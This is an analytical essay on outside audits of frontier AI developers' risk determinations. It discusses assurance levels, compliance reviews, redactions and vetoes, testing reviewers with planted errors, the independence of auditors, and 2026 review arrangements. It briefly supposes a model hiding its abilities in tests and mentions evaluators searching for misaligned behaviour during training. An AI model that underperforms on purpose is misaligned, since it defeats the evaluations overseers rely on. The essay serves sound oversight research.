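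At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires more access to private information, depends less on the company's own statements, and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3 the auditor assumes even less, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they want companies and philanthropists to fund research and pilots to make them feasible.

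AAL-4 is out of reach because, to rule out deception, an auditor would have to show that the company has no second set of records and no undisclosed checkpoint. Tracing runs from compute logs can catch careless omissions and some deliberate ones, but the company usually controls the computers that hold the logs. After reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

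METR's study of AI acceleration at Anthropic in autumn 2026 probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR saw a lot of private data and interviewed staff, but it studied only one subject, and Anthropic's researchers collected data for it.

Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't show that a determination is right, because an honest developer can miss an ability that its testers failed to draw out.

### Reviewing compliance only

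*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes a narrower review, in which an outsider assesses whether a company complies with its own safety framework. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues have in mind would also judge the company against regulations and industry best practices. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are the cost, the security risk of sharing information, and possible damage to the company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in, for example, who does the review, what the reviewer may see, and how much the public learns.

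The wording of a developer's framework affects what a compliance review can establish about a determination. If a framework defined High as a score of 80% on a named test, checking compliance would show whether a model was High. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to holistic judgement, so a reviewer could confirm that the advisory panel considered a Capabilities Report and documented its reasons even if the determination was badly wrong.

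But a compliance reviewer can't always accept the developer's determination without checking it, because the safeguards a framework requires usually depend on it. If Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, Anthropic had to do whatever its framework requires beyond that point. A reviewer who accepted Anthropic's word that they hadn't could report only that the company met the obligations that followed from its own determination. That finding would be useful, provided the reviewer stated that it depended on the determination being correct.

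### Redactions and vetoes

Readers can rely on a review more safely if they can check its reasoning, which is difficult when the evidence is private. Under METR's October 2026 transparency policy, a developer may redact non-public information, but METR keeps the right to disclose whether the developer did so and whether any finding depends significantly on what was removed. METR also proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

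The study of acceleration at Anthropic was a hard test of this policy. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR freely share METR's main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, METR admitted that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

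Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The argument is reasonable, since a competitor would badly want to know how to speed up AI research. It was also convenient for a company that planned to sell shares to the public that month, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. The redactions don't seem to have hidden METR's main criticisms, since METR could still publish its doubts about Anthropic's August determination.

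A bigger worry is that, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Another competent reviewer might have read the same 100 pages' worth of evidence and reached a different view. The choice of reviewer therefore matters much more than it would if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

More people could read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A milder option would be a second outside reviewer, under the same confidentiality terms, who could at least tell the public whether they agreed with METR.

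There may be no one checking whether a developer was right to withhold information. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion draws on private evidence, but it did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out of its February report.

A veto gives a developer more control than redaction does. Anthropic had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but didn't use it. A veto can still mislead readers, because they see only the reviews the company allows to be published. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and the company blocks two of those three. Readers would see one unfavourable review in eight instead of three in ten. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked a review, but if a company did block one, readers might never know.

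Jurkovic and colleagues agreed their terms before Anthropic announced more open ones in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can question the redactions in public without revealing what they cover. McCandlish described the acceleration study as separate from this embedded work, so its heavy redactions may not show how the new terms will operate.

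### Testing the reviewer

When the evidence is private, the public relies on the reviewer's judgement as well as the developer's, so somebody ought to test the reviewer's judgement too. How far others can rely on an approval depends mainly on how often the reviewer catches wrong determinations. Suppose that nine in ten determinations are right, and that a reviewer approves 95% of the right ones. If the reviewer also approves half of the wrong ones, an approved determination has about a 94% chance of being right, compared with 90% before the review. If the reviewer approves only a tenth of the wrong ones, the chance is about 99%. There seem to be no published figures on how often any reviewer of AI developers approves right or wrong determinations.

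Planted errors could help show how often a reviewer misses mistakes. A third organisation would change some grades in a file, remove a few transcripts or alter a cut-off, and then count how many of the changes the reviewer noticed. If the reviewer caught ten out of ten, the 95% upper limit on the share of such errors they miss would be about 26%. To get that limit below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 59 out of 59. Reviewers probably miss a larger share of real mistakes, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and a reviewer who expects planted errors reads more carefully.

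It would also help to have two teams judge the same unredacted file separately. METR reported that its staff disagreed substantially about the acceleration at Anthropic, but people who work together on a report tend to influence one another. Each reviewer could write down a probability before reading the developer's conclusion, so that readers could see how much the conclusion changed the reviewer's estimate.

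Reviewers also need enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra before its public release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A finding from a four-day review may well be correct, but readers should know how long the review took.

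### What the present arrangements require

Developers promised much more outside review in the second half of 2026, after a series of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Governments and legislators have their own plans. Few of these arrangements require anyone to test a risk determination.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Must anyone test the determination? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Safety practices at six companies | No, and the accord is voluntary |
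| Anthropic's agreement with METR (October 2026) | Risks, incidents and practices | METR can, but no law requires it |
| Anthropic's work with SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | In effect yes, but SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors (November 2026) | Models' behaviour, alignment tests and safeguards | No |
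| EU Code of Practice | The model, through outside evaluations | No, though the AI Office can investigate |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers that choose to seek certification | Not necessarily |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | The bill regulates the auditors themselves | No |

In the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep that promise with a compliance review that did not test whether its models had crossed a threshold.

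ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire partly as a way to meet the accord. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It can set its own priorities within that run, but thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

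Findings like these could undermine a determination. For example, if Apollo found a model hiding its abilities in tests, any rule-out that depended on low scores would look doubtful. But none of the four has to judge whether its findings undermine a determination. A follow-on study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest, as it would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

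NPR notes that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and can't find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators produce new evidence about the model, but the developer still decides what that evidence means. The Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, which means a public body could test a developer's determination.

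California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it wouldn't require anyone to be audited. Another California bill, SB 813, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Whether a certifier tested developers' risk determinations would depend on the standards it applied.

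### Whether an auditor can afford to say no

Plans that rely on competing private auditors have a well-known weakness, which Keller Scholl describes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Scholl is replying to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Under Freedman's plan, the government would set safety standards and license private verification organisations, and developers who opt in would get partial protection from liability. Freedman hopes this would keep the facts separate from politics.

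Scholl expects the verification organisations to do the minimum the standards demand and to compete on speed and cost, because the developers are their clients. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank went to another that would. The agencies had government certification too. Any penalties were years away and never large enough to threaten them, while a strict agency would have lost business at once. Scholl adds that in Fathom's version, the only serious penalty a verification organisation can impose is refusing certification, which loses it the client.

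Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from picking the auditor that suits them. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, and requiring people who move between the industry and auditing to wait before starting their new role. They also propose new payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could take away their accreditation.

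Accreditation alone probably wouldn't satisfy Scholl, since official status didn't make the rating agencies careful. The auditor of auditors addresses his concern better, because inspectors who read audit files every year could punish a lax audit long before a disaster exposed it. Auditors could also still compete under random assignment if those who caught more planted errors received more of the work.

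Independence depends on more than fees. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A reviewer with a legal right of access could report that a determination was wrong without worrying that the developer would deny them access in the future.
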